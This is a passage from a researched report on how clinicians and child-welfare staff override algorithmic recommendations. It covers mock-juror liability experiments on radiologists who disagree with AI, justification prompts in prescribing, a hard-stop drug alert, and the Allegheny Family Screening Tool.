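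Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist quoted by Carey (2026) in *ECR*, estimates that radiologists disagree with AI in up to 5% to 10% of reports. He argues that trends matter more than any single case. If everyone in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the problem is probably with the AI, but if only one radiologist does, it may be with that radiologist.

That last inference is risky, because the outlier may be the only person catching the AI's mistakes. Singling out radiologists for frequent overrides also gives them a reason to agree with the AI. A department can reduce this problem by checking each disagreement against the patient's final diagnosis. The Royal College recommends auditing AI results against pathology or the patient's final outcome where possible, and the same data could show which overrides were right.

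### Keeping results outside the patient's file

Hospitals can keep AI results without storing all of them in the patient's file. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, whose approval the college announced in *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), advises against permanently storing AI outputs unless a physician has incorporated them into the reporting process. It also suggests that practices monitor how often physicians override the AI. A practice could follow both recommendations by keeping a separate log for quality control. It would still have to check local law, since the college notes that some states may require radiologists to report the AI's output.

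British hospitals may keep more of the AI's output in the patient's images. In a draft of the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows*, AI systems send their findings to the hospital's image archive. One accepted format permanently embeds the AI's marks in a copy of the image. The college prefers marks that users can switch off, so that trainees can form their own opinion first. That preference concerns what readers see before deciding, not what the hospital saves afterwards.

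A separate log may not remove the fear of disagreeing with the AI. Carey reports that radiologists at a European congress in March 2026 worried that a disagreement could be used against them, even though the session was about monitoring AI. Courts might also be able to demand the log. There have been few legal cases about healthcare AI, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), so radiologists can take little reassurance from the law. And if patients cannot see the log, they lose evidence they would have had in their own file.

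The case for deleting the AI's result is weak on present evidence. The measured benefit, from one small experiment, is about two fewer false positives in 40 readings, while patients and hospitals would certainly lose information. A larger trial could compare three rules: keeping the result in the patient's file, keeping it in a log that counts both right and wrong overrides, and deleting it.

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Radiology Workflow*, published by the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, defence attorney Terrence Schafer recommends that radiologists who reject an AI finding write down why. A good explanation could protect them if the patient later sues, but writing it takes time, and radiologists who accept the finding can skip this step.

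## Mock jurors judging radiologists who disagreed with AI

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice in the United States must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor's conduct fell below the standard of care, and that this caused the injury. The standard is roughly what a careful doctor in the same specialty would have done. Missing a tumour is therefore not negligent in itself, because a careful radiologist might have missed it too. Mello and Guha (2024) write in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* that if the doctor used software, the patient must also show that it was unreasonable to follow the output or to depart from it.

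An AI's finding does not change that standard. R. James Brenner, a radiologist and lawyer quoted in AuntMinnie's *CAD marks* (2005), said that the judgment of "a reasonable and prudent radiologist" matters, not the presence of a mark. But the finding can be persuasive evidence. Jurors see the image after someone has pointed out the tumour, and *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin on how hard it then is to convince them that a trained specialist could excusably have missed it. A stored AI flag weakens the defence that the tumour is obvious only in hindsight, because the software marked the spot before anyone knew the outcome.

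Courts can admit such evidence. In *Gray v. Fairview Gen. Hosp.* (2004), the Ohio Court of Appeals held that the result of mammogram software was not hearsay, because hearsay is an assertion by a person. The court did not decide whether the software was reliable, because the patient's lawyers had not raised that objection at trial.

### Five versions of the same lawsuit

After the experiment on kept and deleted AI results, Bernstein, Baird and other colleagues tested how jurors would react to an AI's finding in a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*. The 1,334 participants, all US adults, read about a patient suing a radiologist over a missed abnormality, which was a brain bleed for 652 of them and lung cancer for 682. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five versions of the story, which are described in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses,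 who's at fault?* Participants counted as siding against the radiologist if they answered that the radiologist had not met the duty of care.

| What participants read | Sided against radiologist, brain bleed | Sided against radiologist, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
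| AI flagged it; false discovery rate of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had flagged the bleed, the share of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher than with no AI (p = 0.01). When it had flagged the cancer, the share was 13.5 points higher. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share was not significantly different from that with no AI (p = 0.33), but the margin of error is about 12 points, so the AI's miss could have protected the radiologist somewhat.

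Some extra blame is reasonable, because an AI warning gives a radiologist more reason to look again. Whether the jurors were too harsh depends on how reliable the warning was, and most of them had no information about that.

### What an error rate tells a juror

The researchers gave participants the AI's false discovery rate and false omission rate. The false discovery rate is the share of an AI's flags that are wrong. The false omission rate is the share of the cases it clears that do have the abnormality. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 head scans, 59 of which show a bleed. It flags 100 scans, and 50 of those show a bleed, so its false discovery rate is 50/100, or 50%. It clears the other 900, and nine of those show a bleed, so its false omission rate is 9/900, or 1%.

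In the bleed case, telling jurors the AI's false discovery rate removed the penalty for disagreeing with it, and telling them its false omission rate helped radiologists who had agreed with it. The changes in the cancer case went in the same direction but were only 5.6 and 7.1 points. If the groups were roughly equal in size, either change could easily be due to chance.

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein says that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and that learning otherwise makes them more sympathetic to radiologists. This explanation fits the effect of the false discovery rate well, but the false omission rate could have worked differently. An AI that is wrong about only 1% of the scans it clears sounds very accurate, so jurors may have concluded that a bleed it missed must have been hard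 to see.

The two explanations make opposite predictions about a worse AI. Jurors told that the false omission rate was 10% should be more forgiving if Bernstein is right, but less forgiving if they were judging how hard the bleed was to see. The experiment tested only one value of each rate, so it cannot distinguish the two explanations.

In a real trial, the patient's lawyer could also use the false discovery rate against the radiologist. In the example, a scan has about a 6% chance of showing a bleed before the AI reads it and a 50% chance after the AI flags it. The lawyer could argue that no careful doctor dismisses a 50% chance of a brain bleed. Participants who heard the rate without that argument may have been more lenient than a real jury.

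The two sides might not agree on the figure. If the same AI, just as accurate on bleeds and healthy scans, read 1,000 scans of which only six showed a bleed, about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. The rates also depend on how the hospital sets the software. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* plots how both rates change for a mammography AI as it removes more images from radiologists' workload.

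In the Ohio case, the defence expert told the jury that if the software left a calcium deposit unmarked, there was "greater than a 99% chance" that the film showed no malignant calcium. That amounts to a false omission rate below 1% for this kind of finding.

### Reading the scan before and after the flag

The group's next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, tested whether a different workflow would protect radiologists. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the story that 282 adults read, in which a 50-year-old patient arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The doctors wanted to give t-PA, a drug that can worsen a brain bleed, so they first ordered a CT scan. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, the radiologist reported no bleed, and the drug caused irreversible brain damage.

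In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI, then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same conclusion both times. Of the 142 participants who read the first version, 106 (75%) sided against the radiologist, compared with 74 (53%) of the 140 who read the second. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33.

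The single-reading figure is close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment, and the double-reading figure is close to that experiment's 56.3% for a radiologist working without AI. A first reading without AI may therefore remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. The second experiment had no version without AI, though, so this comparison is across two experiments.

Participants may have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion, or simply for looking twice. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, could distinguish between these reasons. The experiment also does not show whether a double reading protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

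Jurors' approval does not show that the procedure is safer for patients. The patient in the story suffered the same injury either way, and participants in the heart-sound experiment were no more accurate when they decided before seeing the AI's answer. A hospital could adopt double reading, reduce its legal risk and still miss as many bleeds as before. It would also pay for the extra time. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says each practice has to weigh that cost against the legal benefit.

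### From hypothetical verdicts to radiologists' decisions

Participants in both experiments read a short written story and responded individually, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors. Most real malpractice claims settle out of court, as Penn State Health News notes, although lawyers may consider likely verdicts when they negotiate.

Deliberation could make the effect larger. Suppose courts drew juries of 12 at random from people like those in the bleed experiment. About 56% of juries would start with a majority against the radiologist with no AI, compared with about 92% with an AI flag. If the starting majority usually prevailed, a 17-point difference between individuals would become a 36-point difference between juries. But expert testimony could reduce the effect, particularly if it included error rates.

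Neither experiment measured what radiologists do. Jurors' attitudes can affect a diagnosis only if radiologists expect the penalty and give it some weight when they read a scan. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which over 52% reported fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. That doesn't show that the fear changes their readings, and the experiment on kept and deleted results found only a small difference in behaviour.

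The override model gives a rough estimate of how much jurors' judgments could shift radiologists' decisions. Jurors penalised radiologists for rejecting a correct flag, which raises *O*, the loss from overriding right advice. The chance of losing in court rose from 56.3% to 72.9%, and if *O* rose in proportion, it would go from 10 to about 13. With *F* still at 10, the threshold for overriding would rise from 50% to about 56%, so a radiologist who thought a flag was 55% likely to be false would now accept it. The real shift could be smaller, since most readings never lead to a lawsuit.

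The results give radiologists less reason to accept a wrong all-clear from the AI, because jurors who were not told its error rates were not significantly more lenient when it had also missed the bleed. The verdicts can therefore help explain the extra false positives in the X-ray experiment, but not the extra missed cancers.

Telling jurors the false omission rate could change this. With that information, only 34.0% sided against a radiologist who had missed the bleed along with the AI, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI. A radiologist who expected jurors to react this way would have less to fear from following an AI's "normal" result. If *F*, the loss from following wrong advice, fell in the same proportion, from 10 to about 6, the threshold for overriding that result would rise from 50% to about 62%. Disclosing error rates could make radiologists more willing to reject false alarms,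 but also to accept a "normal" result they doubt.

### Accepting advice that turns out to be harmful

Both experiments concern missed findings, so they do not show how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a false alarm. Bernstein, quoted in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), worries that doctors will protect themselves by ordering more scans and exams. False alarms can also do more serious harm. In the stroke story, a radiologist who accepted one might have kept the patient from getting a drug they needed.

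The closest evidence comes from an experiment on chemotherapy doses. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

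The researchers included German doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often settle whether a doctor was negligent. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
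| Nonstandard | Accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Americans rated doctors about 0.4 points more favorably if they had followed the AI, whichever dose they gave. This is a direct sign that following the AI protects doctors from blame, since the treatment and the harm were the same and only the AI's advice differed. When German doctors were the raters, following the AI improved ratings by about 0.8 points for a nonstandard dose but made no significant difference for the standard dose. German adults rated doctors who followed the AI slightly more favorably for the standard dose and almost the same for the nonstandard one.

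The American results replicate those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which reported a similar experiment with 2,000 people recruited in March 2020. They are also compatible with the *NEJM AI* results, in which agreeing with the AI gave no significant protection, because that experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

These ratings suggest that jurors would be fairly lenient towards a radiologist who accepted a false alarm, but the inference is indirect. Participants rated reasonableness instead of reaching a verdict, and the decision they rated was about choosing a dose, not whether a scan shows a bleed. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded nearly half of the 2,291 Americans who took part, for not finishing or for failing attention checks, so those who remained may have been unusually careful readers.

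### Court rulings and proposals to change the law

There are few real cases. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. The most relevant is the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), which concerned doctors who had followed a wrong recommendation. A family clinic used heart-screening software that classified a young man as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects, and he died weeks later.

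According to Mello and Guha, the court allowed a trial on the claim that the doctors should have scrutinised the software's output or reached the right answer independently. Following software therefore does not guarantee legal protection, though the court did not find the doctors negligent. It dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence gave the doctors the final decision. A contract that gives a human the final decision can therefore also leave that person with more of the blame.

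Rulings on doctors who rejected an AI's warning are harder to find. Experts told Bettelheim that few precedents show how AI might change malpractice liability in fields such as radiology. The radiologist in the Ohio mammogram case had no software result to accept or reject when reading the film, so the case doesn't show how a court would treat a doctor who rejected one.

The American Medical Association has proposed a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In November 2026 the association also called for federal and state laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients.

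The effect of a shield on overrides would depend on its wording. If it applied only when an AI's error caused the injury, it would protect a doctor who followed incorrect advice, but not one who overrode correct advice. In the model, that lowers *F* and leaves *O* unchanged, which gives doctors another reason to defer to the AI. A law that protected reasonable decisions whether the doctor followed or overrode the AI would avoid this.

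## Prescribers required to write a reason for ignoring an alert

Some organisations let reviewers override a recommendation only if they explain why in writing. A large randomised trial tested such a rule in antibiotic prescribing. The software applied a fixed guideline rather than AI, displaying an alert when a clinician diagnosed something like a cold and then ordered an antibiotic. The trial is still useful because it randomised the override policy itself, among working clinicians treating real patients, which none of the experiments with radiologists did.

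Viruses cause most acute respiratory infections, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. A clinician who prescribes an antibiotic for a cold is therefore overriding a correct recommendation, which is underreliance.

### What the prompt asked for

Meeker and colleagues reported the trial in 2016 in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, it involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and lasted 18 months. All the clinicians received education about the guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned each practice to some combination of three interventions, or to none:

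- Suggested alternatives: the software offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- Accountable justification: clinicians who ordered an antibiotic against the guideline had to explain why.
- Peer comparison: clinicians received a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the colleagues who had the lowest rates.

Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, describe how accountable justification worked in a pilot for the trial. The alert summarised the guideline for the patient's diagnosis and asked the clinician to type a reason for prescribing. It also warned that the reason would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If the clinician typed nothing, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If the clinician cancelled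 the order, nothing about it appeared in the record. Clinicians could still prescribe without anyone's approval. The alert did not appear for patients with chronic conditions, such as heart failure, that exempted them from the guideline.

Typing a reason takes a few seconds, so the researchers were relying mainly on clinicians' concern for their reputations. They expected clinicians to avoid choices that colleagues would see as contrary to the guideline. Clinicians can tell from the alert which choice those colleagues will approve of, just as some people in Tetlock's experiment knew their listener's politics.

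### Prescribing during the trial and afterwards

Meeker and colleagues measured how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics at visits where the diagnosis did not call for them.

| Group | Start of trial | Month 18 | Change relative to controls, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
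| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |

Inappropriate prescribing fell by 18 percentage points among clinicians who had to justify it, but it also fell by 11 points among the controls. Prescribing was already declining, and the controls had also received the education and knew that researchers were watching. The effect of requiring a justification is the remaining 7 points, or about one fewer unnecessary prescription for every 14 visits. A clinic that introduced the requirement without a control group would have attributed the full 18 points to it.

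The effect faded after the researchers switched the prompts off. CIDRAP reports that over the next 12 months, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group, while it kept falling among the controls, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The two groups no longer differed significantly. The peer comparison group rose less, from 4.8% to 6.3%, and stayed significantly below the controls. The follow-up used its own statistical model, so its starting figures differ slightly from those at month 18.

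The model of override costs predicts this result if the prompt made overriding more burdensome without changing what clinicians believed, because they would return to their old threshold once the burden disappeared. The researchers similarly suggest that clinicians quickly noticed that the prompts had gone, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of clinicians' professional self-image. Jeffrey Linder, the follow-up's first author, suggests in Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) that clinics might keep the interventions permanently.

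### Mixed results elsewhere

The pilot found no effect of the prompt. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% among its 28 clinicians, whether or not they received any intervention. The odds of an inappropriate prescription were almost identical for clinicians with and without the prompt (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.29). All 28 worked in one clinic, so those with the prompt may have influenced those without it. The year's 46 inappropriate prescriptions were also too few to detect a moderate effect.

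A trial of opioid prescribing is more informative because it tested a weaker version of the rule. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) studied 22,616 patients with new pain, such as a sore back, who had not recently taken opioids. Every clinician who ordered an opioid for one of them saw a guideline, and some also had to type a justification. But the committees that governed the record systems asked the researchers not to insert a statement when a clinician left the box empty, so clinicians could ignore the request without anyone being told.

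The justification requirement had no clear effect (adjusted odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 1.18). Across all groups, clinicians went ahead with 88% of the prescriptions after seeing the guideline. The trial doesn't establish that the prompt needs the default statement to work, because the confidence interval includes a large reduction and clinicians prescribed opioids to only 3.1% of the patients, which left little room for improvement.

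*Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that used the default statement again, randomising 60 practices with 371 clinicians. One alert appeared when a clinician ordered a prostate cancer blood test for a man aged 76 or over, an age at which routine testing tends to do more harm than good. After 18 months, annual testing was 8.7 per 100 men lower than if it had followed the control group's trend. Nearly all of that difference came from a rise among the controls, so the alert seems to have prevented an increase more than it reduced testing. The alert also listed the harms of testing and mentioned that most colleagues rarely order the test at that age, so the justification may not explain the whole effect.

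Another alert in the same trial shows how requiring a reason can change what clinicians record instead of what they decide. It targeted urine tests ordered without a specific reason for women aged 65 and over. The share of tested women with no recorded reason fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to the controls. But clinicians could lower this figure by recording a symptom and ordering the test anyway, as Persell and colleagues acknowledge, and the total number of urinalyses fell by only about 1 per 100 women. According to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025), the effect on urine tests lasted after the alerts ended, but the effect on prostate tests did not. The urine test effect may have lasted because clinicians had got into the habit of recording symptoms.

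### What clinicians wrote when they went ahead

*A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) examined 560 reasons that 50 primary care clinicians in Chicago typed in response to alerts about opioids, risky drug combinations in older patients, and unnecessary tests.

Clinicians typed a reason in 64% of cases and accepted the default statement in the rest. The reasons averaged 29 characters, or about five words. Most fell into three groups. Some named a diagnosis or symptom, such as "anxiety" or "acute pain". Others gave context, for example that the patient had already tried other drugs or needed only a short supply. The third group mentioned a conversation with the patient, sometimes with just the word "discussed". One clinician wrote only that they were covering for a colleague.

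Three physicians then rated whether each reason justified the decision. They rated 65% as uncertain, and had to discuss 70% of the reasons before agreeing on a rating. An auditor who read only these reasons could not have separated good overrides from bad ones. The ratings don't show that most of the decisions were bad, because the raters saw only the typed text and not the rest of the patient's record. Longer reasons would not necessarily solve the problem, since the farm analysts gave fluent reasons that they had taken from the AI agent.

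The sample also leaves out any clinician who began to type a reason, realised it was weak and cancelled the order. The prompt could therefore prevent many poor decisions even if the reasons on record are poor.

Reasons are more clearly useful for correcting the software. If clinicians keep giving the same good reason, designers can add an exception so that the alert no longer appears in those cases. This works less well when comments are optional. Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, found comments on only 764 of 66,634 alerts (about 1%) that advised less aggressive diabetes treatment for older patients. The most common theme, in 308 comments, was disagreement with the guideline. The randomised trial of these alerts had found no effect on treatment, and the comments suggest that some clinicians considered the advice and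 rejected it.

### Why more compliance helped with antibiotics

Meeker and colleagues chose visits for which the guideline was right, leaving out patients with other illnesses or infections that might have justified an antibiotic. They could therefore count every avoided prescription as a gain. The same prompt could make decisions worse if it were attached to a recommendation that is often wrong.

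Suppose two clinics each handle 100 cases, and a new prompt halves the number of overrides, good and bad alike. The machine is right in 98 cases at clinic A and 70 at clinic B.

| | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, before | 2 | 20 | 80 |
| Clinic A, with prompt | 1 | 10 | 89 |
| Clinic B, before | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Clinic B, with prompt | 10 | 5 | 75 |

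Both clinics start with 80 right decisions, and overrides fall by half at each. Right decisions rise to 89 at clinic A and fall to 75 at clinic B.

The override model can also explain why clinicians prescribe antibiotics that they know will not help. Education has done little to change this, which suggests that ignorance of the guideline is not the main cause. Suppose that prescribing brings the clinician a personal benefit *b*, such as a satisfied patient and a shorter visit, whether or not the guideline is right. The clinician then does better to override when

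*p* > (*O* + *k* − *b*) / (*F* + *O*).

With *F* = *O* = 10, *b* = 6 and no burden, the threshold is 0.2, so the clinician prescribes even if there is only a 25% chance that the guideline is wrong for this patient. A burden of *k* = 6 cancels the benefit and restores the threshold to 0.5. But for a reviewer who gains nothing personally from overriding, the same burden raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. Requiring a reason therefore makes most sense where reviewers have a motive to override that is unrelated to whether the recommendation is right. Radiologists usually have a weaker motive of this kind for dismissing an AI's mark, though they could do it to save time.

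The best reply to this worry is that a prompt may deter bad overrides more than good ones. A clinician with a good reason can type it in seconds without fearing colleagues' judgment, while one without a good reason has to invent something or leave an embarrassing blank. If so, clinic B would lose fewer than ten of its correct overrides. The antibiotic trial could not test this because the visits it measured included almost no correct overrides. The free-text study gives some reason for doubt, since "acute pain" is as easy to type for a poor prescription as for a good one.

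### The same prompt attached to a machine-learning score

*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a current trial that combines accountable justification with a model's estimate of each patient's risk of an opioid overdose in the next three months. At some of the 181 participating practices clinicians see nothing new, at some they see a flag on high-risk patients, and at some they see the flag together with prompts. In the last group, a clinician who starts a flagged patient on opioids, orders a high dose or combines opioids with benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) has to give a reason or dismiss the alert. Giving a reason silences the alert for three months, while dismissing it only postpones it to the next such visit, so clinicians have an incentive to type something.

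The researchers expect results by mid-2027. The trial should show whether the prompts change prescribing, but not whether clinicians override the right predictions. Its main outcome is a score out of three, with one point each for prescribing naloxone (a drug that reverses overdoses), avoiding a high opioid dose and not combining opioids with benzodiazepines. A patient taking no opioids gets the last two points, so withholding an opioid from a patient who needed it would raise the score. Overdoses and hospital visits are secondary outcomes, and the trial is too small to detect a difference in overdoses.

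### An alert that was almost impossible to bypass

Hospitals can go further than asking for a reason. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of an alert that nearly banned prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking the two together greatly increases the risk of bleeding. Nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them junior doctors, took part at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, as was already the practice. In the other group, the software refused the order and displayed a warning that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need".

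Clinicians could get past the refusal by phoning the pharmacist, which brought in a second person as a supervisor's approval would, or by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They entered that reason for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 times an alert would have appeared in the control group. The difference is much larger than the effect of asking for a reason in the antibiotic trial, although it shrank after the first three months.

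Four patients in the alert group got a drug they needed late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and one by three. None came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial after six of its planned seven months. The board had at first questioned whether denying the control group the alert was ethical, because it was so sure the alert would work.

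The alerts had involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a treatment delayed or missed. Whether the alerts did more good than harm depends on how many of the others would have bled if given both drugs. Strom and Schinnar could not say, because nobody had reviewed the records of the patients who did receive both to see how many bled.

As with antibiotics, the guideline was good, but its exceptions were more urgent. A patient who needs warfarin may have a clot while waiting for it, whereas a patient with a cold who is wrongly refused an antibiotic can usually come back. Some clinicians may have given in because overriding was so burdensome, even though they were fairly sure the patient needed both drugs. Alternatively, the clinicians in these four cases may never have weighed the decision and may have just lost track of the blocked order.

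The measure of success could not have revealed the problem, because it also counted giving up on a necessary drug as the desired response. The researchers found the delays only because the ethics board had required them to check for delays every month.

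## Child-abuse call screeners who needed a supervisor's approval to override

An organisation can also require a supervisor's approval for an override. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has had such a rule for its child-abuse hotline since August 2016. A call screener takes each call, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives both of them a score from 1 to 20. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, so the score matters only for the rest, most of which concern neglect.

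According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the first version of the tool predicted, for each child, the risk that a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and the risk that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. The screener saw the highest score across both predictions and all the children in the call. The model used records of earlier welfare involvement, jail bookings and other county services, but not the allegation in the current call. Investigators and judges did not see the score.

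If any child scored 18 or more for removal from home, the software labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". The supervisor could still decide against an investigation, but had to override the label explicitly and justify the decision in writing. Supervisors already had the final say on every call, but the rule made investigation the default for labelled calls.

### How often supervisors followed the default

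The county published these results for December 2016 to November 2018.

| Score category | Calls investigated | Investigated calls that led to services for the family |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 23% | 29% |
| Low | 31% | 35% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% |
| High | 47% | 41% |
| Mandatory | 61% | 45% |

Supervisors therefore overrode the default in 39% of the calls to which it applied. The county cited similar figures in answering whether caseworkers would be afraid to "defy the score". It said that supervisors had full discretion, and that in the tool's first full year they had investigated just 63% of "mandatory" calls and about 30% of the calls with the lowest scores.

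A high override rate is fair evidence that supervisors were not too frightened to override, but it does not show that they overrode the right calls. Many of the calls they declined to investigate involved older children and allegations that did not feel like abuse to the staff. The county thought some of these decisions were mistaken, because hospital data showed that such children faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. However, 35% of the low-score calls that staff chose to investigate led to services, not far below the 45% for mandatory calls. The investigators did not know the scores, so staff seem to have had good reasons for many of these overrides.

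The county worried more about screeners deferring to the model too little than too much. It wrote that its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model" and that it was considering a stronger approach.

In November 2018 Allegheny County adopted a new model that predicts only removal from home and, at the staff's request, uses the current allegation. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) describes the rules that came with it. When the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or under, the screener sees the words "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and a decision not to investigate still needs a supervisor's explicit approval. For calls with low scores and no young children, the default is not to investigate, and staff can override it without that approval. The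 county's current description of the tool, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that staff use the score alongside their experience and clinical expertise, and does not mention approval.

### A fault that put wrong scores on the screen

For more than two years, many of the scores were wrong. When the software looked up a family's records during a call, some queries returned zero instead of the true value, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recognised that these errors created a natural experiment, which no one could ethically have set up on purpose with real reports of child abuse. They could recalculate each score from the correct data, compare it with the score staff had seen, and check whether decisions followed the error.

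Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova analysed the data more fully in a second paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. It covers 10,946 calls from August 2016 to December 2017 in which staff saw a score and had discretion. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and right in 22%, though most errors were small. The fault also affected the mandatory label.

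| | Label shown | Label not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score called for the label | 891 calls | 1,958 calls |
| Correct score did not call for it | 41 calls | 8,056 calls |

Staff had not ignored the tool. After its introduction, the share of calls investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those whose correct score called for the label, and fell from 61% to 49% among the others. (These rates are higher than the county's throughout, probably because the researchers counted a different set of calls.)

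Calls whose displayed score was mistakenly too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated as calls with the same correct score and no error. If staff had followed the erroneous scores, they would have investigated too few of these calls. The extra investigations appear to have been justified, because the underscored calls, once investigated, also had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. They were evidently riskier than even the correct score indicated, and staff had recognised this from other information.

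This rules out blind obedience to the score, but not a weaker influence. The fault did not affect calls at random, and the researchers could not reproduce it to see which earlier calls it would have affected. Suppose staff would have investigated 80% of the underscored calls if they had seen the correct scores, but investigated only 70% because the scores were too low. If they investigated 60% of the less risky calls used for comparison, staff would appear in the analysis to have resisted the error, even though it prevented one in eight of the investigations they would otherwise have made.

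### Missing labels and false labels

The fault also allows a rough test of the approval rule, because it removed the label from more than two thirds of the calls that should have had it. Staff investigated those calls about as often as the ones that kept the label. After adjusting for factors including whether the displayed score was too low, Fogliato and colleagues found that a missing label reduced the odds of an investigation by about 20%, or roughly four percentage points at a base rate of 77%. This fits the county's impression that the default changed few decisions, although calls that lost the label may have differed from the others in ways the analysis missed.

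The 41 calls with a false label are the only ones in which staff needed approval to override a recommendation that the model would not have made. In the first paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that staff were less likely to follow wrong scores even when overriding required approval. In the second, Fogliato and colleagues found signs of a slight automation bias in these 41 calls. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high as for comparable calls without the error. Among investigated calls, those with the error had less than a third of the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. Staff thus seem to have investigated more of the calls that needed it less, which is consistent with overreliance.

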